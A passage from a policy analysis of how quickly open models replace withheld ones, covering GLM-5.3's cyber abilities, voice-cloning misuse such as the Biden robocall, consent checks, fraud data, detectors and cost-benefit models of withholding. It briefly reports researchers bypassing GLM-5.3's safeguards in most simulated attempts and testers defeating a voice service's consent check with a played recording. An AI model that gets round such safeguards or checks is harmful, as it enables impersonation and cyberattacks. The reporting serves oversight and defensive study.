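An open model with similar abilities took longer. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave access only to selected security partners in the meantime. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws, but KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that its skills developed faster than the company expected. A researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights.

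Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, nearly five months after Anthropic's announcement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the lasting ones at Anthropic and OpenAI, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with GLM-5.3 once they had the weights.

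Anthropic judged that its lead had ended. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. Anthropic sells competing models, which gives it a reason to stress the dangers of an open one, but admitting that its lead lasted less than five months does little to promote its own. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, described the result as near parity.

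Simulations by the security firm Irregular found a clearer gap. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

It is hard to say how much of the five-month gap Anthropic caused. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. Anthropic offers its Claude models as services and keeps their weights private, so even a public launch in April would not have provided open weights, and Z.ai might have released GLM-5.3 at about the same time. Anthropic clearly did affect who could use Mythos Preview during those months.

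GLM-5.3 is also much harder to run than an open voice cloner. It needs at least 217 gigabytes, according to KIberblick, while Plachtaa's VALL-E X needs six. Individuals can rent a suitable machine, but few own one, so publishing the weights did not make the model usable on ordinary home computers.

### One benchmark against a composite

GLM-5.3 appears to have overtaken the leading public closed models on the benchmark CyberGym. KIberblick lists Z.ai's own results of 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3, 83.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities, so GLM-5.3 leads Fable 5 by about 11. Epoch AI had warned in June that the benchmark was probably close to saturated, partly because some of its descriptions are too vague for any model to identify the right flaw.

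The models ranked differently on ExploitBench, where the top scores are further from the maximum. Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4 but lower than the scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3's score is 2.8 points below the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, but Z.ai and CAISI ran the benchmark separately and their scores for GLM-5.2 differ by 3 points, so these figures cannot establish the actual gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

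Epoch's cybersecurity index, which combines many such tests, shows open models behind the closed leaders. In a finding dated 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the index and matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The index is a better guide here than a single test because Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity tasks, and a model can improve on one type of task much more than on others.

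The six-to-seven-month gap does not show whether GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview, because the answer depends on the date used to count back. Counting from the release of the weights gives January or February, before Anthropic's announcement, while counting from the date of Epoch's finding gives March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. If the release date is the right one to use, no open model had yet matched Mythos Preview on this index, and the replacement lag had not ended.

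### Small open models and the bugs Mythos found

Some sceptics argued that open models could already do part of what Anthropic was withholding. Epoch AI cites the start-up AISLE, which reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. If recognising such vulnerabilities is enough to count as replacing Mythos Preview, the replacement lag is zero, as it was for VALL-E because of TorToise.

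AISLE's result suggests that small models already had the knowledge to understand these flaws. But Mythos Preview had found the flaws first, and recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program without knowing it exists. A model that raises too many false alarms could also do well on a test of recognition alone but waste a security team's time in practice. Recognising a flaw also does not show that a model can write a working exploit, the area where Epoch saw Mythos Preview's clearest advance.

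The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. At 21 large organisations, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for much extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

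Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was far better at developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. Open models may therefore have lagged by close to zero in finding some flaws and by at least several months in exploiting them, although both abilities belong to the same withheld model.

### What an average gap leaves out

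The table collects the main measurements. Each gives the age of the closed models that the best open ones matched.

| Source and date | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
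| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

The figures are fairly consistent, but they aren't independent. CAISI and AISI tested the same open model, and Epoch's cybersecurity index includes some of AISI's results. The cybersecurity rows also aren't evidence that the gap widened between July and October, because each organisation used different tests.

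Part of the gap goes unmeasured because some models are unreleased. Epoch AI can include only models with enough public benchmark results, and leading companies sometimes keep their best ones private for safety or commercial reasons. A company may also have a model for months before anyone outside hears of it, and a gap counted from the announcement leaves that time out. Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview internally before April. In the earlier cases, Cottier estimated that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, partly to slow the spread of powerful models.

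These measurements also show only how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open models, whereas a developer deciding whether to withhold a capability needs to know how long its new model will stay ahead. AISI said that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of April 2026. GLM-5.3 did arrive within the four to seven months that AISI had measured, if one accepts Anthropic's view that the two models are comparable. But one case does not make the average a reliable forecast, and DeepSeek-V2's lag of 14 months is far outside that range.

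Most of these benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, science and hacking, where many well-funded companies compete. The average lag in those fields may underestimate the lag for a capability that few outsiders are trying to reproduce. Kyutai's voice-embedding model, which no outsider is known to have replaced, may be an example.

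## Voice-cloning misuse and the defences built in the meantime

Delaying the spread of voice cloning protects people if criminals have to wait for it or if somebody uses the time to prepare. The first condition failed almost at once, because people were misusing a commercial voice cloner the month Microsoft announced VALL-E. Further cases followed while VALL-E and Voicebox stayed closed.

| Case | Date | Voice-cloning tool |
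|---|---|---|
| Celebrity voices reciting slurs on 4chan | January 2023 | ElevenLabs, named in many of the posts |
| Faked recording of a Nigerian presidential candidate | 2023 | Not stated |
| Faked recording of a Slovak opposition candidate | 2023 | Not stated |
| Robocall in President Biden's voice | January 2024 | ElevenLabs |
| Misuse that led Microsoft to withdraw VibeVoice | August to September 2025 | VibeVoice, an open model |

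The Nigerian and Slovak cases come from *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel* (2024). Rosenworcel then led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator. In the Nigerian clip, the candidate seemed to be plotting to rig ballots. In the Slovak clip, the candidate seemed to support election fraud and higher beer prices.

Two of the three known tools belong to a commercial service, but this probably overstates how often people use such services. ElevenLabs can trace and close its users' accounts, while somebody who runs TorToise at home has no account to trace.

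### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call that sounded like Joe Biden and urged them to save their vote for November. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) counts 9,581 calls. They displayed the phone number of a local Democrat who was campaigning for Biden but had no part in the calls.

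Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for a rival candidate, wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance on the morning of 20 January. The acquaintance sent back two versions of the recording 76 minutes later. NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) identified the acquaintance as Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, who said the audio took less than 20 minutes to make and cost $1. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

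The voice came from ElevenLabs. Carpenter told NBC News this and provided what appeared to be the original audio file. Pindrop, a voice-security company, analysed the recording and reached the same conclusion, which the FCC accepted.

Carpenter could have used an open model instead. XTTS-v2 had been out for two months, Plachtaa's VALL-E X for five and TorToise for almost two years. TorToise needed half a minute of speech, but recordings of a president are easy to find. Withholding VALL-E therefore did not prevent this call, and releasing it would have given Carpenter one more alternative to the service he used, which cost a dollar.

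ElevenLabs closed the account on 26 January, five days after the calls and four days after NBC first reported them. Carpenter later showed a reporter how to clone a voice on the same platform, evidently through another account. Kramer had also hired Carpenter to imitate Senator Lindsey Graham for automated opinion polls, a job he requested in September 2023. Carpenter said he had assumed the campaigns approved of the imitations.

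The FCC found Kramer by tracing the calls. A telephone-industry group followed several of them back to the carrier Lingo Telecom. Lingo named the company that had sent it the calls, and that company named an affiliated broadcasting firm, whose client was Kramer. The same steps would have worked if Carpenter had made the recording with an open model on a home computer.

Nobody knows how many people stayed away from the polls because of the call. News organisations reported it as an apparent fake by the next day, but they had a White House denial, and the message was an odd one for Biden to send. Someone who hears a relative's voice asking for money has less evidence that the call is fake. Listeners rated F5-TTS clones almost as close to the speaker as real recordings, but they were judging likeness, not trying to spot fakes. Experiments that do ask people to spot fakes also have a weakness,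 because they put participants on guard, while a person who answers the phone at home has usually had no warning.

### Consent checks at commercial services

A voice-cloning service can require proof that the speaker agrees. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, examined six such services in early 2025, using existing audio of one of its employees. It concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

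| Service | Check on the speaker's consent |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | User ticks a box or makes a similar declaration |
| Resemble AI | User must record the voice live |
| Descript | User must record a set consent statement |

Resemble AI's check offered little more protection than a tick-box. The testers got past it by playing a recording from a computer, according to NBC Miami.

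NBC Miami called Descript's check somewhat effective because the statement is hard to fake without cloning the voice on another service, but IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that users could easily bypass it. Both can be true, because the check would be hard to pass for someone who knows of no other voice cloner. With four lax competitors and a dozen open models available, few determined impersonators would be in that position. At most one of the six services had a meaningful check, and it depended on other voice cloners being hard to get.

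ElevenLabs acknowledged misuse of its voice cloner in January 2023 and supplied the voice for the Biden robocall a year later. In March 2025 it still accepted a customer's word that the speaker had consented. Consumer Reports argued that products with so few safeguards may already break consumer-protection law and asked companies to verify consent by technical means. Its test covered only what happens before a voice is cloned. A company may also monitor what its customers generate, as OpenAI does with its testing partners.

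### What the fraud figures can show

Official fraud statistics cover far more people than the individual cases, but they contain little about voice cloning. In 2025 the FBI's internet crime centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). Investment scams, in which criminals may use AI to write messages or imitate celebrities, accounted for about 71 per cent of those losses.

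The category closest to voice cloning is the "distress" scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams, equivalent to about 0.6 per cent of the AI-related total. That figure may include calls without a cloned voice, since crying and a poor connection can also disguise a stranger's voice.

The FBI's AI label may miss cases in which victims didn't realise that a criminal used AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported the bureau's warning that its figures could be understated. The label can also include complaints that mention AI for another reason, such as a bogus investment in an AI company.

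According to the FBI, AI-related investment losses were $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion. The FBI says this demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The comparison does not show that, because much of the difference could be fraud without AI.

The bureau did not record the label in 2023 or 2024, so its data cannot show a trend in AI-related complaints. Data for the wider categories go back three years. In business email compromise, the first row of the table, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment, usually by email but sometimes with a follow-up call.

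| Type of crime | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Complaints mentioning AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 | 135 |
| Confidence and romance fraud, including distress scams | 17,823 | 17,910 | 23,159 | 626 |
| Government impersonation | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 | 260 |
| Credit card and cheque fraud | 13,718 | 12,876 | 18,774 | 139 |

The complaint figures don't establish how much harm open models do. XTTS-v2 came out in November 2023, but complaints in the first two rows barely moved in 2024. Confidence and romance complaints rose by 29 per cent in 2025, when several better open voice cloners appeared, but complaints about credit card and cheque fraud, which seldom requires anyone's voice, rose by 46 per cent in the same year. Something other than voice cloning was clearly pushing complaints up, whether more crime or more willingness to report it.

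Figures from the FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection agency, have the same limits. The agency received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, and reported losses rose by nearly 20 per cent to $3.5 billion. Reports of government imposters rose by 40 per cent, partly because of text messages demanding unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice. The FBI, which defines and collects complaints differently, recorded an 87 per cent rise in government impersonation in the same year.

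Most victims report to neither agency. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official said that reported losses are a fraction of the real ones, and attributed part of the latest rise to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. A few losses that large can raise a total considerably. The 135 business email complaints that mentioned AI involved an average loss of about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all complaints of that type. Criminals may have used AI on richer targets, or companies that lost more may have investigated more thoroughly and discovered that AI was used.

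Financial losses are also an incomplete measure of harm. The FBI describes job applicants who use altered or possibly cloned voices in online interviews, generally to get into a company's computer network. Victims reported losing almost $13 million to AI-related employment scams, but that sum would not include the theft of data or the effect of a false message on voters.

The largest obstacle to judging whether withholding prevented harm is the lack of anything to compare the figures with. VALL-E and Voicebox stayed closed for the whole period, so fraud can't be compared before and after their release. Open and commercial voice cloners were available across borders throughout, so there is no obvious country that went without. If Microsoft had released VALL-E, fraud might have been higher, or criminals might have used it in place of ElevenLabs and stolen the same amount. The complaints are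 consistent with either possibility, so they can't establish whether withholding prevented any harm.

### OpenAI's Voice Engine

OpenAI also withheld its voice cloner, Voice Engine, and, unlike Microsoft or Meta, published a list of steps society should take in the meantime. It first developed Voice Engine in late 2022, around the time Microsoft was finishing VALL-E. The model imitates a speaker from a 15-second sample and, like Voicebox, generates speech from random noise.

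OpenAI used Voice Engine in its products before it told the public that the model could clone voices. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company began showing the technology to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023, used it for ChatGPT's spoken replies that September, and in November offered developers six preset voices, each made from a 15-second recording of a professional actor. Kyutai and Mistral later made the same compromise by offering preset voices with their open models.

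OpenAI announced the model publicly on 29 March 2024. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) said that the company would preview the model but not release it widely "at this time", and that the risks were especially prominent in an election year. The few partners with access had to obtain the speaker's consent, tell listeners that the voice was artificial and prevent their own users from creating voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use.

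Some of the partners' projects show the benefits that are lost when access is widely restricted. Doctors at a hospital group affiliated with Brown University used Voice Engine to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. The voice sample came from a video the patient had made for a school project. Hospitals outside the trial had to find another tool or go without.

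OpenAI advised banks and others to phase out voice-based authentication. It also called for policies to protect people's voices, public education about deceptive AI content, and faster work on tracing where audio and video come from.

The advice was sound but late. OpenAI had had the model for more than a year, and the Biden robocall had happened two months earlier. If any open voice cloner counts as a replacement, the replacement lag for Voice Engine was zero. The policymakers OpenAI briefed in 2023 learned about the model before the public did, but open voice cloning was already available, since TorToise came out in 2022.

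When OpenAI gave GPT-4o the ability to speak in 2024, it offered only preset voices. It did the same at a later launch of speech models, when The Decoder noted that GPT-4o's broader abilities seemed to have replaced Voice Engine. OpenAI then began selling voice cloning to selected companies as Custom Voices. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access, but still only for "eligible customers".

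OpenAI's current rules are stricter than any of the checks that Consumer Reports tested. According to its developer guide, a customer must get approval through the sales team. The speaker must then read a fixed consent sentence aloud, and the system rejects any voice sample that does not match the speaker in that recording. An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way.

An impersonator with an open voice cloner could in principle generate the consent sentence in the victim's voice, as with Descript. The approval process is probably the stronger barrier, because customers must identify themselves to OpenAI. OpenAI lets every customer of its developer platform create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice". Most people who want a voice for a product can use one of these, so the company loses little business by restricting cloning.

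### Voice authentication at banks

A bank that identifies callers by voice uses the same kind of speaker-recognition model that researchers use to score clones. The customer records a sample when signing up. On later calls, the system compares the caller with the sample and accepts the caller if

similarity(caller, stored sample) ≥ threshold

Voice verification accepts callers whose voices score above a similarity threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also locks out more customers who have a cold or a poor connection. The method works as long as real customers score well above impostors. By mid-2024, that gap had closed on at least one benchmark, where clones made by ByteDance's Seed-TTS scored higher on average than real recordings of the same people. On those averages, a threshold that rejected the typical clone would also reject the typical customer.

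A bank's system need not perform as badly as that. It may use a different recognition model, and it can run a separate test for synthetic speech. The dispute over OpenAI's advice to phase out voice authentication is roughly about this point. ValidSoft's *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024) rejected the advice as "misguided and incorrect" and likened it to retreating while the threat grows. ValidSoft sells voice authentication, so it stood to lose a good deal of business if the advice was followed.

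The company has a point, because the alternatives to voice checks have weaknesses too. The FBI received 67,456 complaints about breaches of personal data in 2025, and stolen data often includes the answers to security questions. But a bank that drops voice authentication no longer has to make sure its test for synthetic speech works on every new voice cloner, including ones it has never heard of. A bank can reduce both risks by using the voice as one check among several and never accepting it as sufficient proof for a large payment.

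Banks had plenty of notice, since Microsoft warned in January 2023 that voice identification could be spoofed. OpenAI was still urging institutions to stop relying on it in March 2024 and again in June, 17 months after Microsoft's warning, which suggests that many had not acted.

### The US rules on robocalls

The FCC acted faster than the banks, ruling on 8 February 2024, 18 days after the Biden robocall, that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover AI-generated voices. Because those limits were already in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the FCC did not have to wait for Congress. It explained that a cloned voice can persuade people that someone they trust wants them to do something.

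Kramer's punishment took longer, and the new ruling played little part in it. In September 2024 the FCC fined him $6 million for displaying a false phone number, which is illegal whether or not the voice is cloned. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the FCC did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the robocall limits. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million.

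NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported that jurors acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the calls but told the jury he meant them as a warning about AI. He also argued that the state's voter-suppression law did not apply because New Hampshire had held its primary in defiance of the national party, making it only a straw poll.

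A civil case did apply the robocall law. In November 2025 a federal court entered judgment for three voters and the League of Women Voters, finding violations of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the Voting Rights Act and two state laws. It awarded each voter $7,500 and permanently barred Kramer from running similar campaigns. Kramer never appeared in court to contest the case, which the court treated as a motion for default judgment (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025), so the judgment is a weak test of the law.

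Kramer refused to pay either the voters or the FCC, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The FCC was working on further AI rules when Donald Trump won the 2024 election but has since leaned towards looser regulation, according to the same report. Trump was also considering pressuring states to stop regulating AI, which attorneys general in 36 states opposed.

Such rules work best on companies with a licence and a reputation to protect. Lingo paid, which gives other carriers a reason to check more carefully who is sending calls through them. A gang that phones pensioners from abroad is already committing fraud and has little to fear from one more offence. But the rules apply equally to voices from paid services and open models, so they remain useful however many models people can download.

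### Watermarks and detectors

A watermark helps only if the person making the fake leaves it in. OpenAI can insist on a watermark because it runs Voice Engine on its own computers, and it tells customers to preserve any watermark in the voices they create. Users of an open model can switch the watermark off, an objection Kyutai raised. A watermark can confirm that a recording came from a particular service, which would have been useful in the Biden case, but the absence of one does not show that a recording is genuine.

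Detectors look for traces that voice-cloning software leaves by accident. Pindrop identified the robocall as synthetic and named ElevenLabs as the source. Conditions were favourable because the recording was public, thousands of people had received it, and it was made with one of the best-known services. A private call to one person usually leaves no recording to analyse.

New models are a harder problem, because a detector learns from examples of known ones. Meta's classifier for Voicebox shows the risk, because it probably relied on the traces of one vocoder. Notable open-weight speech models came out about once every seven weeks between March 2025 and June 2026, and many have their own codecs. Detector makers have to collect samples from each model and retrain, which they cannot do for a model that somebody has modified privately.

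When cloned voices are rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 100 of them from cloned voices, and its detector correctly classifies 99 per cent of both real and cloned voices. It will catch 99 of the clones but also flag 9,999 genuine customers, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be correct. The bank could not block every flagged caller, but it could ask them for a second proof of identity, which would inconvenience 1 per cent of genuine callers and stop most of the impostors.

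## What a replacement lag implies for the safety value of withholding

Although records of misuse cannot show whether withholding VALL-E prevented any harm, a simple model can at least show what the answer depends on.

### Estimating the harm avoided

Suppose a developer withholds a model and an open replacement appears L months later. Let h be the number of harmful incidents a month in which people would have used the model. Let s be the share of those incidents that they would have carried out anyway with other tools. Then

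value of withholding = h × (1 − s) × L + later harm avoided − benefits forgone

The first term covers the lag itself. The second covers harm prevented after the lag because somebody used the time to build defences. The third covers the good uses people had to do without.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a voice cloner, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the lag is eight months and criminals would use the model in 100 incidents a month, 70 of which they would otherwise carry out with other tools. Withholding the model prevents 30 incidents a month, or 240 in total. If they would carry out 95 of the 100 with other tools, withholding prevents only 40 in total. Cutting the lag from eight months to 40 days, while keeping the figure at 70, would reduce the total by the same amount.

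Preparation can matter as much as the delay. If banks use the eight months to install checks that prevent five incidents a month for the next two years, withholding avoids another 120 incidents. This figure includes only checks that the banks would not have installed anyway. The benefit from preparation may have been small for voice cloning, since OpenAI was still urging institutions to give up voice identification 17 months after Microsoft's warning.

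To subtract the benefits, the developer has to express them in the same unit. If it judges that the good uses lost each month are worth as much as preventing ten incidents, the total loss over the lag is equivalent to 80 incidents.

| Share other tools could serve | Do banks prepare? | Avoided during the lag | Avoided later | Benefits forgone | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | 240 | 120 | 80 | 280 |
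| 70% | No | 240 | 0 | 80 | 160 |
| 95% | Yes | 40 | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| 95% | No | 40 | 0 | 80 | −40 |

In the last row, withholding does more harm than good, but the row probably overstates the forgone benefits, because audiobook makers can use other tools just as fraudsters can. If those benefits shrank in the same proportion as the harm, they would be about 13 instead of 80, and withholding would be slightly worthwhile.

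The formula also assumes the replacement arrives all at once, whereas open models usually improve gradually. If the share of incidents for which no other tool would work falls steadily from 30 per cent to zero over the eight months, withholding avoids 120 incidents during the lag, half the original figure.

Announcing the model also does harm if it spurs rivals to replace it sooner. Suppose the replacement took eight months but would have taken 11 without the announcement. At 30 incidents a month, losing those three months leads to 90 more incidents. But if the developer had kept quiet, the banks would have had no warning, and their checks would not have prevented 120 incidents. On these numbers, the announcement is worth making, but only if the banks act on it.

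### The faster of two routes

When a developer withholds a single part, such as an audio encoder, people can get round the gap by rebuilding the part or by using a different model. The lag is the shorter of the two times:

lag = min(time to rebuild the part, time until another open model does the same job)

The second time is zero if such a model already exists, as F5-TTS did when ByteDance released MegaTTS3. Making the withheld encoder harder to rebuild would have made no difference, because downloading F5-TTS would still have been faster.

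The same applies to Voxtral TTS, which Mistral released without its encoder two months after Qwen3-TTS was released complete. For anyone content with Qwen3-TTS, the lag was zero and withholding avoided nothing. A few people may have needed Voxtral, perhaps because it sounded better in their target's language. If two out of 100 incidents a month needed Voxtral and therefore a replacement for its encoder, withholding would have avoided four incidents in the two months before a workaround appeared. The figure would be higher if the workaround's approximate clones were too poor to use.

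Legitimate users did not lose much either, since they could use Qwen3-TTS or pay Mistral. Leaving out the encoder therefore probably had little effect on safety in either direction, whatever Mistral's reason.

Withholding part of a model adds the most safety when the model is the first to have a capability. Kyutai TTS may have come close to being first in French, where it scored well above the open models that Kyutai tested it against.

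### When a short delay is worth a lot

A few months' delay matters more if each incident could be catastrophic. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025) reports that Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help relatively ordinary people obtain and use biological weapons. Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, expected several other developers to build similar models soon.

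If a freely downloadable model of this kind added a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of an attack that killed 100,000 people, it would cause an average of 100 deaths a month. A four-month delay would then save 400 lives on average, even if nobody used the time to prepare. This result depends on the one-in-a-thousand estimate, which nobody can check against experience. Adler acknowledges that obtaining laboratory materials may be a bigger obstacle than expected, so the true figure could be far lower.

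A short delay is also valuable if defenders can finish their work within it. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), whose main example is Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that the companies that used the model might have needed only a few weeks' lead to fix their software. They had nearly five months before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. Defences against biological attack, such as vaccines and stocks of protective equipment, take much longer to prepare. A delay of a few months would postpone such an attack but leave little time to prepare for it.

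The third favourable condition is a shortage of rivals, which lengthens the lag and leaves attackers with fewer other tools. High costs contribute to this shortage, as they did with GPT-3, whose first equivalent with downloadable weights took 23 months to appear. They can also limit who can use an open model once it exists. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, made this point in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Lambert roughly estimated that running a model on that scale might take about 100 H100 graphics processors and cost $10,000 a day, which would put it out of reach of most teenagers with an internet connection.

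GLM-5.3 weakens that argument. Its smallest version is 217 gigabytes and would fit in the memory of three or four such processors. Whether it fully matches Mythos Preview is disputed, but an attacker doesn't need a model as large as Anthropic's if a much smaller one can do most of the same work.

### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls her version of the preparation window an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, which may be before any developer demonstrates it.

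Toner argues against trying to stop a capability from spreading indefinitely because matching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper every year, even as training the world's best model gets more expensive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, whose final training run alone cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the training cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing than GPT-3 did.

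A permanent restriction would therefore have to cover more developers each year, and eventually individuals. Toner compares this to a world where building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, and researchers can by forecasting it sooner, for example by testing how much current models help novices. Earlier forecasting looks especially attractive in the simple model above, because a warning three months earlier gives banks three more months to prepare without depriving anyone of a useful AI model.

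Bernardi and colleagues divide the preparations into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the harmful act harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage afterwards. If a fraudster phones a bank in a cloned voice, telephone companies could trace the caller so that they face a real risk of prosecution (avoidance), and the bank could call the customer back before making a large transfer (defence) and freeze or refund a fraudulent payment (remedy). These measures work equally well whether the voice comes from ElevenLabs, Qwen3-TTS or a human impressionist. Unlike withholding, they don't prevent a patient from recovering a lost voice.

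Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on this approach, which they call resilience, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restricting access gains "at most a few months" and relies on a single chokepoint that one breakthrough in cheap training could remove. Their main precedent is software that automatically searches for security flaws. These tools have outperformed people for years and are free to download, but they mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than an attacker. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes of this sort were painful, and that 15-year-olds could once take down major shopping sites. They also accept that restricting access to advanced AI may help in the short run.

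Much of their argument is about governments. They fear that officials who try to stop a capability from spreading will end up licensing models and controlling research. The US government went some way in that direction in June 2026. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, it banned worldwide access to Mythos and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. A company that keeps its own model private doesn't restrict anyone else's research, so most of these objections barely apply to it.

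Lambert raises an objection that does apply to companies, which is that if one private firm has the best tool for finding flaws, everyone else depends on that firm to decide whose software it checks. Withholding also gives up two benefits that Lambert suggests a strong open model could bring: organisations could adapt it to secure their own systems, and outsiders could use it to judge how dangerous such models are.

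Lambert nevertheless calls the 6 to 18 months by which open models trail closed ones "a total blessing". Lambert criticizes the step from one worrying model to a general case against open weights. Lambert thinks similar alarms over GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 came to nothing, but neither model could do what Mythos Preview can, so those cases are weak evidence about it. Lambert concedes that cybersecurity may turn out to be a "red line" for open release. The gap was also shorter than six months if GLM-5.3 counts as a replacement.

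A practical weakness of resilience is that it requires many separate organisations to act. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the US government's record on this is poor, and that restrictions appeal to officials partly because they require action from only a few companies. Choosing resilience over withholding is a bad choice if nobody then funds it. In the simple model, withholding and resilience are separate terms that add together, so a delay still avoids some harm when nobody prepares.

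### Withholding is reversible, but release is not

A developer that withholds a model can release it later, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but it can't take back a released model once people have copies, as Microsoft discovered with VibeVoice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of managing open-weight risk. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework together.

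The asymmetry makes waiting more valuable when the developer expects to learn something. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a release would add 100 incidents a month, and a nine-in-ten chance that it would bring benefits worth as much as preventing 20 incidents a month. The developer could find out which is true by running a three-month trial with selected users. Suppose also that a rival will release an equivalent model in eight months, after which the developer's decision no longer matters.

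Releasing at once risks 100 extra incidents a month for the eight months until the rival arrives. There is a one-in-ten chance that the model is harmful, so the expected harm is 80 incidents. Running the trial first loses three months of benefits if the model is harmless. The chance of that is nine in ten, so the expected loss is equivalent to 54 incidents, and waiting is better by 26. If the rival were only three months away, the expected harm from immediate release would be just 30 incidents, and the trial would not be worthwhile. The break-even lag is just under five and a half months.

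The advantage disappears if the developer neither tests the withheld model with outsiders nor watches what people do with similar ones, because it will know no more in three months than it does now.

### Comparing a release with existing tools

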